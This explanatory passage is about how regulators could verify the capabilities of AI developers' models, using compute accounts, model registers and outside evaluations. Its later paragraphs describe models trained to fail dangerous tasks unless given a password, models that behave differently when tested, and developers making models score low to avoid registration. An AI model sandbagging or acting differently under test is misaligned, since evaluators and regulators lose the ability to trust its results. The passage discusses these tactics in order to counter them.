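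A leading developer can make distillation harder by keeping its best model private or limiting who can use it. It also has records of unusually heavy use. In early 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on output from its Claude models. A regulator could ask for such evidence when an actor's model seems more capable than its compute would explain.

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with enough memory can download and run these models without doing any training. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. This estimate treats an open model as having caught up unless the closed model is significantly better. If the open model must score strictly higher, the lag is six months.

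The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate it by almost a factor of two. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. The gap also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that the best open model was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

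Because of these releases, any actor with two servers can run a model that matches the best closed models of several months earlier, even if a regulator has proved that the actor never trained anything. The regulator should therefore assume at least this level of capability. Total compute can't be used to tell whether an actor has such a model, but it still limits how many copies the actor can run.

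### Training across several sites

Searching for large buildings is a good way to find large training runs only if each run needs one large site, and this is already becoming less true. OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said that the compute for GPT-4.5 "was not available as part of one cluster", according to *GPT 4.5*, so the company had to train the model on several. This doesn't show that distance no longer matters, because separate clusters can be next to each other or hundreds of kilometers apart.

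Barnett treats further progress as one of the main ways limits on training could fail, since it would widen the gap that small unmonitored clusters leave in the MIRI draft treaty. Governments could respond by lowering the size at which monitoring begins or by asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a competent actor might disguise it. Further progress matters less for a regulator that already adds up an actor's chips across providers, because the five rentals of 600 H100s total 3,000 whether or not the actor can train one model on all of them. It would still affect how seriously the regulator should take the upper limit of 1.03 × 10^25 operations for a single run.

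### Checking the models themselves

Because compute is such an uncertain guide to how capable an actor's best model is, a regulator could ask to see the models. It would need a register of all the actor's models, including those only its own staff use. Each entry could list the model's training compute, any earlier model it was built from, where its weights are stored, its latest test results and a digital fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the weights.

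The compute account would help the regulator check that the register is complete. Suppose the actor with five providers registers one model that took 3 × 10^24 operations and shows logs of experiments that took another 3 × 10^24. That leaves 4.3 × 10^24 of its 1.03 × 10^25 operations unexplained, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3.2 needed, so the regulator should ask what the chips were doing. The check would miss a model that the actor had downloaded, stolen, or modified with little compute.

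A model should also stay on the register after its owner claims to have deleted it. Its weights take up around 1 terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and Barnett thinks it may be infeasible to prove to other states that every copy is gone.

Outside evaluators could then test the registered models. Scher and Thiergart see three difficulties: making sure evaluators test the right model, protecting both sides' secrets, and designing tests that work. For the first two, they suggest running the test inside sealed-off hardware that accepts only code both sides have approved, and confirming that the weights match those the actor uses in practice. But existing chips may not be secure enough to stop a government from cheating.

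The third difficulty is harder to solve with hardware. A low score may mean that the model is weak or that the evaluators failed to draw out its full ability. Ho and colleagues note that scores often depend on the wording of the task, the software around the model and how much compute it may use to answer. Evaluators should therefore treat a score as a lower bound on what the model can do. They also need to test each important capability separately, since a single overall score can hide unusual strength in one area.

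A developer could train a model to fail dangerous tasks unless the user enters a password. A model might also behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. Evaluators could compare the test results with logs of the model's ordinary work. They could also train the model briefly on the tasks it failed and check whether the skill returns quickly. This training requires access to the weights, which companies guard closely.

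In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made voluntary promises to give outside evaluators access. The value of that access for verification depends on what evaluators can see. An evaluator who tests a model shortly before its release learns nothing about a stronger one that the company uses internally. Epoch AI points out that leading companies do not always release their most capable models, for safety, business or competitive reasons. To find those models, evaluators would need to see the register and the compute account as well as the models the company chose to show them.

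Laws in the EU, California and New York impose some duties on developers, but none creates a full register. The EU AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of models above its threshold and to evaluate those models, mainly when putting them on the market. California's SB 53 goes further on unreleased models by requiring large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to have safety plans and report incidents.

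All three laws use training compute to decide which models to cover, so they can miss capable models trained with less compute. The threshold is 10^26 operations in the two state laws and 10^25 in the EU's. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 would be below the state threshold, and Kimi K2.5 would be below both. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, 3% below the EU threshold. A regulator could cover such models by also requiring registration of any model that scores above a certain level on a test, though developers would then have a reason to make their models do badly on it.
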